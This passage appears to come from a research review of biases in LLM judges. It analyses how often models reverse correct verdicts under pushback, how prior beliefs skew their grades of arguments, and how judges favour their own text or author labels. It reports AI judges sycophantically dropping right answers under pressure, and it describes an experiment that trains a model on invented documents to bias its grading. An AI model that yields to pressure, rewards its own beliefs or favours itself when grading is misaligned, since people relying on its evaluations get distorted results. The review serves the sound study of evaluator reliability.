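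The models did respond to the truth as well. Under every challenge, they gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones. Whether a challenge improves accuracy therefore depends on how often the judge was right to begin with. Let p be the share of first verdicts that are right, R the share of right verdicts that the challenge overturns and W the share of wrong verdicts that it corrects. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × W − p × R

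Kim and Khashabi chose their cases so that about half of the first answers were right. The challenge "The answer should be C" corrected 92.9% of the wrong answers but overturned 75.7% of the right ones, which at p = 0.5 raises accuracy by 0.5 × 92.9 − 0.5 × 75.7 = 8.6 percentage points. If the same rates held for a judge that was right 80% of the time, the challenge would lower accuracy by 42 points. Rabbani and colleagues challenged only correct verdicts (p = 1), so accuracy could only fall or stay the same. After they told GPT-4o mini that its previous answer was incorrect, its accuracy on speakers with true answers fell from 75.1% to 25.4%.

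Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini would change their verdicts on 100 pairs of chatbot answers when challenged. The judges changed 2 of 200 verdicts when the researchers repeated the prompt and none after a neutral request to reconsider. A challenge in favour of the losing answer reversed 49% of verdicts, and 74% when it claimed that outside experts disagreed. For pairs with human preferences, 64% of the reversals moved away from the human choice. Most reversals went in this direction because 68% of the first verdicts had matched the human choice, although the judges changed a smaller share of those (45%) than of the verdicts that had not matched it (54%).

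The 49% figure is a poor estimate of how often an ordinary objection succeeds. In a follow-up test, Dutta and Moharir chose which answer the challenge would favour without regard to the judge's first verdict, so the challenge supported that verdict about half the time. Only 19.4% of verdicts changed, and 49.4% of the final verdicts matched the favoured answer, slightly below the 51.3% after a neutral request. These figures imply that about 9% of verdicts moved towards the favoured answer and about 11% moved away from it, so the judges often dropped a verdict that the challenge supported. They also imply that a challenge against the first verdict succeeded only about 18% of the time, far less than in the main test. Something besides the favoured answer probably differed between the two tests.

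*Jagged Judges* extends the evidence to nine newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models classified safety, toxicity, machine authorship, and hedging and refusal in political answers. The researchers applied five kinds of pressure for up to ten turns and compared yes-or-no verdicts with scores from 1 to 5. They generally counted score changes only if they were at least two points.

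| Pressure | Yes-or-no, first turn | Yes-or-no, tenth turn | Five-point, first turn | Five-point, tenth turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| A counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| A counterargument from a claimed expert | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| Arguments from three claimed reviewers | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| Another LLM that adapts its arguments | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

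Of these challenges, only "Are you sure?" adds no information. The others contain arguments, which a judge may reasonably consider. Adding a claim of expertise to the counterargument had little further effect. Citing three reviewers had a much larger effect, but that challenge also contained three arguments instead of one, so we cannot tell how much of the effect came from the appearance of consensus.

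According to the study's summary, judges changed 25% to 71% of their verdicts under scripted pushback. This range matches the averages for the yes-or-no tasks under pressure from the three reviewers, from toxicity at the low end to machine authorship at the high end, and not the range between the most and least stable judges. The researchers also selected difficult items for most tasks. On a random sample from one safety dataset, pressure from the three reviewers changed 16.3% of verdicts, compared with 29.0% on the difficult items.

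The judges differed considerably in how often they kept their verdicts under pressure. Averaged over all tasks and types of pressure, Grok-4.1 Reasoning kept 81% of its verdicts, Gemini 3 Flash 80% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 79%, while GPT-5 kept only 42%. The three steadiest judges were also the only ones that reasoned at length before answering, because the study turned off extended reasoning in the OpenAI and Anthropic models. Their steadiness may therefore come from the extra reasoning rather than from their training. Steadiness under repetition did not predict steadiness under pressure. Claude 4.6 Opus changed the fewest verdicts under trivial alterations (2%) but gave way in 44% of cases under sustained pressure.

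When judges changed their verdicts under scripted pressure, 56% to 63% of the changes were away from the correct label, and the share rose to 70% when another LLM adapted its arguments. The Meta researchers conclude that sycophancy outweighs accurate reassessment, but the percentages alone do not establish this. A judge that is right 60% of the time and changes its verdicts at random would also make about 60% of its changes in the wrong direction. The percentages do show that a verdict changed under pressure is no more trustworthy than the original. To reconsider a disputed grade, the evaluator would do better to put both arguments side by side in a new session, which produced the largest accuracy gain in Kim and Khashabi's comparison.

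Verdicts on contested items were the easiest to overturn. In Dutta and Moharir's main test, challenges reversed 43% of verdicts on pairs where the two judges had initially agreed and 75% where they had not. *Jagged Judges* reports a smaller difference for safety labels, where the three reviewers changed 26.6% of yes-or-no verdicts when the human labellers had been unanimous and 37.0% when they had split. Arguments about policy and ethics often divide human graders too, so a judge's verdicts on them may also be easier to reverse.

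## Do judges mark down arguments whose conclusions they reject?

Even with a neutral prompt, a judge may already treat an argument's conclusion as true or false, and this can affect the grade. This confound matters more than any other for argument quality, because a grader has to be able to rate a careful argument as good even if its conclusion is false, and an unsupported claim as weak even if it is true. Evaluators can easily swap the order of two essays or delete an author's name, but they can't remove the conclusion and still have an argument to grade.

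Among other biases, CALM tests for a closely related one called fallacy-oversight, which Lai and colleagues describe as looking only at whether the conclusion is correct and missing errors such as circular reasoning. Psychologists have long known of a similar tendency in people, called belief bias, to accept an invalid argument when its conclusion is believable and reject a valid one when it is not.

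### Logic puzzles with true and false conclusions

Graders can disagree about the quality of an everyday argument, but a syllogism, which draws a conclusion from two premises, is either valid or invalid whatever its subject. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, used 1,280 syllogisms to measure how much belief in a conclusion affects the verdict on validity. Some conclusions were true, such as "some dogs are canines", and others were false, such as "some dogs are cats".

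When Qwen2.5-32B answered directly, it accepted every valid syllogism with a true conclusion but only 61% of those with a false one. It rejected 98% of invalid syllogisms with false conclusions but only 68% of those with true ones. These two gaps average about 35 percentage points. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the average gap to about 10 points for Qwen2.5-32B, and from 21 points to less than 2 for Qwen3-14B.

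Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. They subtracted a model's average internal activity when it answered "invalid" from its average when it answered "valid", which gives a direction in the model's internal space. They did the same for "true" and "false". The two directions were fairly similar, and adding the truth direction changed the model's verdicts on validity. These models therefore seem to represent validity and truth in overlapping ways.

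*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. Accuracy was 10.8 points higher on average when logic and believability agreed than when they conflicted. The gap was under 2 points for the best models and reached 46.9 for a weak one. But the largest gaps may have little to do with belief. Half of the syllogisms use invented words such as "blargs", and Poddar and colleagues group these with the unbelievable ones. Their counts imply that a model that called every syllogism invalid, regardless of content, would score 78% where logic and believability agree and 26% where they conflict, a gap of 52 points.

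### Adding the word "not"

Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied persuasion rather than logic in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*. They built a collection of 27,756 arguments on opposing sides of 1,263 claims, of which 473 were matters of opinion, 442 were misinformation and 348 were harmful. They had 15 models rate how persuasive a text was on a scale from 1 to 7.

The simplest test by Zahraei and colleagues uses a bare claim and its negation. One judge gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" a 6. It praised the second sentence for relying on evidence and scientific consensus, although the sentence contains no evidence. Human raters gave both sentences a 1 because neither offers any reason to believe it.

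Every model showed a gap on average, though a smaller one than in this example. On harmful claims, the negated version scored 0.78 points higher with Qwen3-4B, 1.05 with Qwen2.5-7B, 1.57 with GPT-4o mini, 2.51 with DeepSeek v3.2 and 2.56 with Aya Expanse 8B. The largest average gap was 3.4 points, from Tulu 3 8B on misinformation.

Zahraei and colleagues tried four prompt templates, including one that told the judge to assess the rhetoric regardless of whether it agreed. None removed the gap for harmful claims or misinformation, and instructions to set agreement aside widened it in 35% to 43% of conditions. The researchers also found that, even with such instructions, a bare assertion in line with a model's training could outscore a well-made argument for the other side.

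They then read the explanations that eight models gave when they awarded at least 5 points to a bare assertion. In 88% of these cases, the judge acknowledged that the text lacked evidence. One judge gave a 6 to the claim that looks and behaviour do not reveal sexual orientation, and wrote, "Although it lacks supporting evidence or elaboration, its straightforwardness makes it persuasive." In another 11%, the judge credited the text with a vague scientific consensus, and in 1% with specific studies that the text never mentioned. If we can take the explanations at face value, the judges usually noticed the missing evidence but gave it too little weight, so a reminder to look for evidence may not help much.

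### Essays, debates and source documents

The essay and debate tests are more relevant to real grading because a one-sentence claim is hardly an argument. Zahraei and colleagues ran them with seven models on 100 pieces of misinformation and 100 harmful stereotypes. In the essay test, the judge graded well-written essays with the same structure but different conclusions. In the debate test, two debaters argued the true and false sides in speeches with the same structure, and the researchers swapped the speeches to rule out a position effect. A third test gave the judge an authoritative document that supported a claim and measured how often the judge followed its prior belief instead of the document.

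The table shows four judges that appear in all the tests. The first three columns give how many points higher the acceptable side scored than the harmful one, and the last column uses misinformation.

| Judge | Bare claims | Good essays | Debate speeches | Belief overrode the document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.86 | 3.40 | 2.22 | 90% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.57 | 2.76 | 2.05 | 39% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1.83 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 19% |
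| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.68 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 89% |

The four judges had similar gaps on bare claims but very different ones on essays, so a test on bare claims is a poor guide to how a judge will treat essays. Llama 3.1 8B hardly marked down essays for harmful conclusions, yet it usually ignored documents that contradicted its own answers.

Asking for explicit reasoning increased the bias in 40% of conditions. OLMo's gap on debate speeches rose from 0.36 to 2.86 points. Reasoning had the opposite effect on syllogisms, perhaps because a logic puzzle has a definite answer that can be worked out in steps, while reasoning about a speech can bring in outside information about the topic. The judges' explanations often cited factual accuracy rather than rhetoric.

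### Teaching a model about an invented person

One objection is that these judges may be rewarding accuracy rather than agreement with their own opinions, since bleach does not cure Covid. To separate the two, Zahraei and colleagues needed a subject with no factually correct answer.

The researchers invented a person, Dr Soriel Anvik, and wrote 1,002 documents praising him and 836 criticising him. They trained one copy of OLMo 3 7B on the praise and another on the criticism. Each copy then graded the persuasiveness of claims and arguments about Anvik, and the researchers compared these grades with the ones the model gave before this training.

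After training on praise, the grade for "Soriel Anvik is honest" rose from 1 to 6, and the grade for a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. After training on criticism, the grade for "Soriel Anvik is selfish" rose from 1 to 7. The average changes were smaller. The copy trained on praise graded bare positive claims about 1.2 points higher and strong negative arguments about 1.1 points lower. The copy trained on criticism graded negative claims 1.3 points higher and positive ones 1.7 points lower. These averages are more trustworthy than the individual examples because some of the starting grades look erratic. Before training, "Soriel Anvik is honest" received a 1 and "Soriel Anvik is compassionate" a 7, although both are bare claims about someone the model had never encountered.

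Since Anvik does not exist, neither copy can be more accurate about him, and the shifts in opposite directions must come from the training documents. This is good evidence that what a model has learned to believe can change its grades. But a thousand documents in praise of someone give a judge trained on them some reason to think him honest. The experiment therefore shows that the judge's beliefs affected a grade that was supposed to be about rhetoric, not that the judge was no longer aiming at truth. The training was also far more repetitive than usual, with 40 passes through the praise and up to 500 through the criticism, so ordinary training on a few documents may have a weaker effect. Even so, a company that trains a model on its own publicity should be careful about using it to grade arguments about the company.

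Zahraei and colleagues also compared Tulu 3 after each of three training stages. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate example answers. The second, direct preference optimisation, trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and the third rewards answers that a program confirms are correct. With the first prompt template, the gap on misinformation rose from 2.44 points after the first stage to 3.29 after the second, then fell to 3.14 after the third. The gap on harmful claims rose from 1.97 to 2.44, then fell to 2.38.

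So most of the increase came from training on preferences. Zahraei and colleagues blame the training data rather than the training method because the bias persists across all three stages. But the data and the method change together between stages, so this persistence doesn't show which is responsible. The comparison also starts after supervised fine-tuning, so it cannot show how much of the bias existed before any of these stages.

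### Could the lower grades be deserved?

Zahraei and colleagues asked mainly about persuasiveness, which is closer to effectiveness than to cogency. How persuasive a text is depends partly on what its readers already believe. *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion* (Durmus and Cardie, 2019) studied this factor on public debate forums. A judge that predicts how typical readers will react could reasonably expect them to resist an essay in favour of drinking bleach, and so give it a low score. This justification is weaker when the prompt tells the judge to consider only the rhetoric.

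Even a grade for cogency may reasonably depend on whether the conclusion is true. If a valid argument has a false conclusion, at least one premise must be false, and cogency requires acceptable premises. Two essays with the same structure can therefore differ in cogency, so part of the gap on essays may be deserved. But this cannot justify a 6 for a bare assertion, which has no premises.

Safety training is another possible explanation. It teaches models to refuse harmful requests, and a judge may give a low grade to anything that resembles one. Gemma 2 9B gave a 7 to the claim that Black people should be allowed to own property, but gave a 1 to the same claim about white people, on the grounds that it perpetuates racism. The low grade is unlikely to reflect a judgment that the second claim is false, and looks more like a reaction to the subject. Safety training can't explain every case,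 though, because it doesn't cover Soriel Anvik.

Most of the models in the study are also small or superseded. Larger models did not consistently have smaller gaps. Gemma 2 27B had nearly the same gap on harmful claims as the 9B version (1.82 against 1.86), and Qwen2.5-32B had a larger one than Qwen2.5-7B. DeepSeek v3.2, one of the largest and newest models tested, had one of the largest gaps.

Evidence from a related task is more encouraging. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) told judges to mark answers to factual questions solely against a reference answer, then replaced the reference with a false one. On science questions with a random replacement, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 96.0% to 36.2%, because they often rejected answers that matched the false reference. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The standard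 version of Qwen3-30B lost 49 points, while the version that reasons before answering lost 14. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement matched a judge's own mistaken belief, which suggests that the judges' beliefs caused it. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, although Lee and colleagues conclude that all judges suffer substantial drops.

GPT-5's result does not show how it would grade a good essay for a conclusion it rejects, because following a reference answer is easier than grading an essay fairly. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) tests this more directly, because the models rated arguments that earlier researchers had designed to be strong or weak. Most models' ratings did not reliably match the intended strength. o3-mini and a small Mistral model did better on arguments about drilling, and only Gemini 2.0 Flash did better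 on arguments about the DREAM Act, a US immigration bill. The ratings do not show whether the models' beliefs or some other weakness caused the errors.

### Taking sides on questions that divide people

Many policy and ethical questions have no agreed answer, and chatbots often respond to them neutrally. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models are also neutral when they act as judges, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral 7B and two Llama 3.1 models. The questions came from ten datasets and covered topics on which people tend to disagree, including moral dilemmas, political controversies and matters of taste.

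Radharapu and colleagues first had each model answer the questions itself, with the option of calling them debatable. The model then judged short answers for each side, written by another copy of itself. It either compared them in pairs, with ties allowed, or scored them one at a time from 0 to 10. The researchers counted "debatable", a tie or two equal scores as neutral. On controversial questions, the share of neutral responses was 79 to 96 percentage points lower when the models compared pairs than when they answered the questions themselves, and 46 to 68 points lower when they scored answers one at a time. It was 35 to 75 points lower when they judged full debates between two copies. The judges tended to answer "no" to unsettled scientific questions, such as whether cranberry juice prevents urinary infections, and to favour saving more lives in moral dilemmas.

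Part of this fall comes from the change of task. A person who has no opinion on the death penalty can still find one essay about it better than another, and a fair judge should then pick a winner. On the 0 to 10 scale, even a one-point difference counted as taking a side. To show that a judge favours a position, an evaluator would need to find that the same side keeps winning across several pairs of arguments on the same question, matched for quality.

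Some results suggest that the judges did respond to quality. Radharapu and colleagues noticed that pointwise judges often gave equal scores when both sides were well argued. When they replaced the full answers with a single word such as "yes" or "no", GPT-4o gave them very low scores, unlike the judges that rewarded bare assertions in Zahraei and colleagues' tests. The prompt asked GPT-4o to consider depth and helpfulness, which a one-word answer lacks, and GPT-4o probably had weaker beliefs about the questions. Judges may give bare assertions high grades only when their beliefs are firm and the rubric is loose.

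A judge can also be wrong about where the political centre is. *PoliticsBench* (2026) had three LLM judges place responses on a political scale, with positive scores for the left and negative scores for the right. A clearly left-leaning response averaged 50.1, a clearly right-leaning one −62.3 and a balanced one 15.5. The balanced response may have leaned slightly left, and the scale measures political position rather than quality. But if the judges were wrong about the centre, they would mark down some even-handed essays under a rubric that rewards balance, and their strong agreement with one another would not reveal the mistake.

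## Do judges favour text written by themselves or by other models?

A grade can also depend on who wrote the argument. Suppose a school asks Claude to grade three equally good, unlabelled essays on bottled water, one by Claude, one by GPT and one by a student. If Claude gives its own essay the highest grade, it shows self-preference, a judge's tendency to grade its own output above equally good text by others. If it grades both model-written essays above the student's, it favours model-written text in general. If a grade changes when the school adds the line "written by an AI", Claude is responding to a label. Removing author labels prevents only this last effect, because a judge may still prefer a certain way of writing.

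### Do models recognise their own text?

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tests whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised news articles from two datasets that include human-written summaries. The researchers then showed each model its own summary next to another one, without labels, and asked in one test which summary it had written and in a separate test which was better. They ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

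GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Llama 2 could distinguish its own summaries only from human-written ones. All three models tested tended to prefer their own summaries, most strongly when the alternative was written by a person. However, the human summaries came with the datasets and may simply have been worse.

Panickssery and colleagues then trained versions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. Training on 500 articles raised their accuracy above 90%. The better a version recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as picking the summary with more vowels, fell on the same line.

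This is some evidence that recognition causes the preference, though Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that it is not proof. The two tests used almost the same prompt, and both asked for "1" or "2" as the answer. A model trained to answer with the number of its own summary in one test may simply do the same in the other.

The study also did not measure which summaries were better, but it offers indirect evidence. If two models apply the same standard to the same pair, their probabilities of choosing their own summary should add up to 1. The sums were above 1, so on some articles both models preferred their own. But two models can have different standards without either recognising its own text. A model that favours brevity will write short summaries and prefer short ones, whoever wrote them.

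### Do judges just prefer predictable text?

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a rival explanation: judges favour text they find predictable, and a model's own text is usually predictable to it. The standard measure is perplexity. For a text of N tokens (words or parts of words),

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

where p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gives to token i after reading the prompt and the tokens before it. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and if it gives every token 0.1, the perplexity is 10. Low perplexity means that the model could easily have written the text itself.

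Wataoka and colleagues used Chatbot Arena, a collection of conversations in which people voted for the better of two chatbots' answers. They sorted the pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and checked how often six older open models, such as Vicuna-13B, chose each answer. Five of the six tended to choose the answer with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people. For most of the models, it made little difference whether one of the answers was their own. Newer Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also responded to perplexity more than people did.

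If this explanation is right, a judge will favour anything that resembles its own output, including essays by similar models and perhaps a student's essay that a chatbot has polished. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) similarly describes judges as "effectively equating textual quality with per-token likelihood", and warns that the preference may extend to other companies' models because their training data overlap.

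However, the evidence is only a correlation, and predictable answers may also be clearer or more fluent. Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the model with the highest self-preference on their measure. A more direct test is to record the probability a judge assigns to each answer and check whether its preference shrinks after controlling for that probability. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) applies this test to judges' preference for models of their own family, meaning related models from one developer.

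### Subtracting the real difference in quality

A judge that prefers its own text may simply be right, because a stronger model's text is often better. The evaluator therefore needs an independent measure of quality. Wataoka and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with human votes on pairs that included one of its own answers. Their counts were:

| | GPT-4 chose its own answer | GPT-4 chose the other answer | Total |
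|---|---|---|---|
| People chose GPT-4's answer | 1,852 | 108 | 1,960 |
| People chose the other answer | 160 | 118 | 278 |
| Total | 2,012 | 226 | 2,238 |

The simplest correction is to subtract the rate at which people chose GPT-4's answers from the rate at which GPT-4 chose them:

2,012/2,238 − 1,960/2,238 = 89.9% − 87.6% = 2.3 percentage points

Without the correction, a judge that chose its own answer nine times out of ten would look extremely biased. Wataoka and colleagues calculate bias differently. GPT-4 agreed with people on 94% of the pairs where people chose its answer, but on only 42% of the pairs where they chose the other one. The researchers subtract the second rate from the first to get a bias of 0.52, and conclude that GPT-4 has a significant self-preference.

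But a fair judge can have a gap this large if its own answers are usually better and the human votes contain errors. Suppose that GPT-4's answer is better in 90 of 100 pairs, and that people pick the better answer 90% of the time. They will choose GPT-4's answer in 82 pairs and the other answer in 18, and half of those 18 votes will be mistakes. A judge that always picks the better answer agrees with people on 81 of the 82 pairs but on only 9 of the 18, a gap of 0.49. The simpler subtraction also makes this judge look biased, because it chooses GPT-4's answer in 90 pairs and people choose it in 82.

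Two studies from 2025 make the correction in other ways. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the simple subtraction but replaces the human votes with the majority verdict of three other models. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answers over Llama 3.1 70B's in 52.3% of pairs, and Llama chose Qwen's answers in 50.0%. The three outside models chose Qwen's answers in 54.5%, so Qwen slightly underrated itself by this measure, even though it chose its own answers more often than Llama did. In a separate check, the outside models agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 pairs. The outside models are a poor reference for comparing model-written essays with human ones, because they may favour model-written text themselves.

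Chen, Wang and colleagues also had another model rewrite both answers in the same style, which reduced Llama 3.1 8B's excess preference for its own answers over Llama 3.1 70B's from 18.7 to 7.2 points. This suggests that style accounts for part of the preference, although rewriting may also have narrowed real differences in clarity.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use a regression, which in simplified form is

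judge's score = α + β × human score + γ × own

where own is 1 if the judge wrote the text and 0 otherwise. The coefficient β measures how closely the judge follows human scores, and γ is the extra credit for its own text. If α is 0, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, two answers with a human score of 0.5 receive 0.65 if the judge wrote them and 0.40 if it did not. The full version also accounts for how lenient each judge is, which quality it is grading and whether the text comes from a model in the same family.

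Spiliopoulou and colleagues applied this to 5,364 answers and summaries by nine models. Three trained people had rated each text on up to six qualities, including its logic. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave extra credit to their own texts and to those of other models in their families. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet gave their own texts almost no extra credit, and Llama 3 8B marked its own texts down.

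The human ratings had an average Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.28, although all three raters gave the same score in 81% of cases. Alpha can be low when most scores are the same, but any noise in the ratings means they miss some real differences in quality. Those differences may then appear as bias in the regression if the judge's own texts are better than average.

### Why judges favour their own mistakes

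Questions with verified answers allow quality to be measured without relying on anyone's rating. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used such questions in mathematics, general knowledge and coding, and looked at pairs of answers in which exactly one was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own in 86% of cases in mathematics and 73% in general knowledge. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers, but when they did give one, they tended to prefer it more often.

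This can happen without any favouritism. A judge that misunderstands a problem when answering it may misunderstand it again when grading. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's bad answer with another model's bad answer to the same question:

self-preference = P(choosing its own bad answer) − P(choosing another model's bad answer)

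The better answer on the other side of the comparison stays the same. If the judge chooses the substitute just as often, its mistake has nothing to do with who wrote the text. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the tests from four earlier studies with this control, on 37,448 comparisons. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, leaving 10.4%. The results varied widely between judges:

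| Judge | Task | Chose its own bad answer | Left after the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | General knowledge | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | General knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | General knowledge | 43.2% | +0.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | Chatbot requests | 43.5% | +22.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Chatbot requests | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

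The small model Qwen2.5-0.5B chose its own bad answers about half the time, as it would by guessing, and chose other models' bad answers about as often. Guessing probably also explains why this model overrated itself by 41.7 points in *Beyond the Surface*. A judge that guesses picks its own answers 50% of the time, so if they should win only 8% of the time, it appears to overrate itself by 42 points. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models show less self-preference, but part of the improvement may be because larger models can tell good answers from bad ones.

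Roytburg and colleagues find the opposite tendency, with clearer self-preference in larger models, particularly Qwen2.5. GPT-4 shows no self-preference on the kind of news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues used. It was much less likely to choose its own poor summaries than other models' poor ones, though GPT-5 rather than a person decided which summaries were poor.

The control has a weakness, because two wrong answers may not be equally convincing. A judge that calculates 7 × 8 as 54 will prefer its own 54 to another model's 63, even if it has no bias towards its own text. Roytburg and colleagues therefore also ran the control using only substitutes with the same wrong answer as the judge's. The results were similar but less precise, so shared errors probably don't explain all of the remaining self-preference.

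Whatever the cause of self-preference, a model whose essay rests on a bad inference may well miss that inference when it grades the essay.

### Telling the judge who wrote the text

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated the effect of writing style from the effect of a label. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences describing events, characters, settings and styles. Because the models wrote no text, their selections could not reveal their writing style. The selections still differed enough between models that a simple classifier could identify the model behind one 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

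The same ten models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 for originality, depth, coherence and how much they gave a storyteller to work with. Without labels, seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores than other models'. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but almost every other judge also rated its selections highly. After Chae and colleagues accounted for selection quality and judge strictness, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges that gave nearly every selection one of two adjacent scores. The judges still differed a great deal in how they treated their own selections, so some may be biased even though the average is near zero.

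Chae and colleagues see this as evidence against the perplexity explanation, because each judge should find its own selections the most familiar. But all the models chose from the same sentences, and the researchers shuffled their order. A judge's own selections may therefore have had about the same perplexity as other models' selections, which makes this a weak test.

In the second experiment, Chae and colleagues paired selections that a judge had scored similarly, one made by the judge and one by another model. They then described each selection to the judge once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". The same selection scored 0.43 points higher on average when described as the judge's own, regardless of which model had made it. The table shows the change from the unlabelled score for six of the judges.

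| Judge | Labelled as its own | Labelled as another model's | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |

All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Claude Opus 4.7 raised the scores of selections labelled as its own and left the others almost unchanged, while GPT-5.5 lowered the scores of the others and barely changed those labelled as its own. This is the clearest evidence that a claim of authorship can change the grade a current model gives, because only the label changed.

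Chae and colleagues repeated the labelling test on research proposals, which are closer to arguments than story ingredients are. The same models wrote the proposals, and another model then made their style more uniform. On a 10-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. It had no reliable effect on whether the judge expected the proposed method to work, which is probably the criterion closest to cogency. In the story test, the label had its smallest effect on coherence (0.29 points). Such labels may therefore sway scores for reasoning less than scores for originality, but neither test measured argument quality directly.

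A label naming a model can also sway judges through that model's reputation. Chae and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Saraf and colleagues in which three commercial judges gave higher scores to blog posts labelled "Claude" and lower scores to posts labelled "Gemini". Gemini marked down posts that carried its own name, which is hard to explain as self-preference. The effect is not universal. In the CALM tests, revealing the authors' names to GPT-4-Turbo changed no more verdicts than repeating the prompt did. An evaluator can separate the effect of reputation from the effect of seeing any name by adding an invented model name as a control.

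The most common label in practice may be "AI". In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave people and LLM judges the same information, labelled as written by either a human or an AI. Both trusted it more under the human label. The models' attention, the internal weighting of different parts of the input, was more concentrated on the label than on the content, and their verdicts were less certain under the AI label. The difference in trust shows that the label had an effect, because the texts were identical, but the attention result alone does not show that the label decided the verdict.

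Trust is different from argument quality. Chatbots sometimes invent facts, so an AI label gives readers some reason to be wary of a text's factual claims, including an argument's premises. But the label gives no reason to think the conclusion follows less well from those premises. Sun and colleagues suggest that models trained on human preferences may learn people's reliance on labels.

The label effect may also hide a preference for model-written text. Suppose a judge scores unlabelled model-written essays 0.3 points too high, but takes off 0.3 points when they are labelled as AI-written. It will appear to treat human and model authors equally when the essays are labelled, but will favour model-written text once the labels are removed.

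### What the GPT-4.1 debate speeches can tell us

The five judges that rated GPT-4.1's debate speeches above those of the expert human debaters were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen-2.5-32B, o3-mini and GPT-4.1 mini. Strict self-preference cannot explain the result, because none of the five wrote the speeches. GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini may have favoured a model from their own company, but Claude, Llama and Qwen come from other companies.

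The judges gave very low scores to speeches by GPT-2, so they don't favour text just because a machine wrote it. They may still favour the style of modern chatbots, whichever company made them. This would fit the perplexity explanation, but Sternlicht and colleagues did not measure how predictable the judges found the speeches.

The speeches also differed in form, since the human ones were transcripts of recordings, while GPT-4.1 wrote its own as text, with paragraphs, an opening, three arguments and a summary. Transcribed speech tends to look untidy next to prose, even when the reasoning is just as good. Llama 3.3's explanations of its scores most often described the GPT-4.1 speeches as coherent and clear. Sternlicht and colleagues acknowledge that a bias towards style may have raised the scores. Clarity and structure deserve some credit when the task is to judge an opening speech, but much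 less when the rubric is for cogency.

It is also possible that GPT-4.1's speeches really were better. Sternlicht and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that modern models may match or surpass human experts, and the agreement between judges from four companies gives this some support. But that agreement is weaker evidence if the judges all favour the same kind of prose, because they would then make similar errors.

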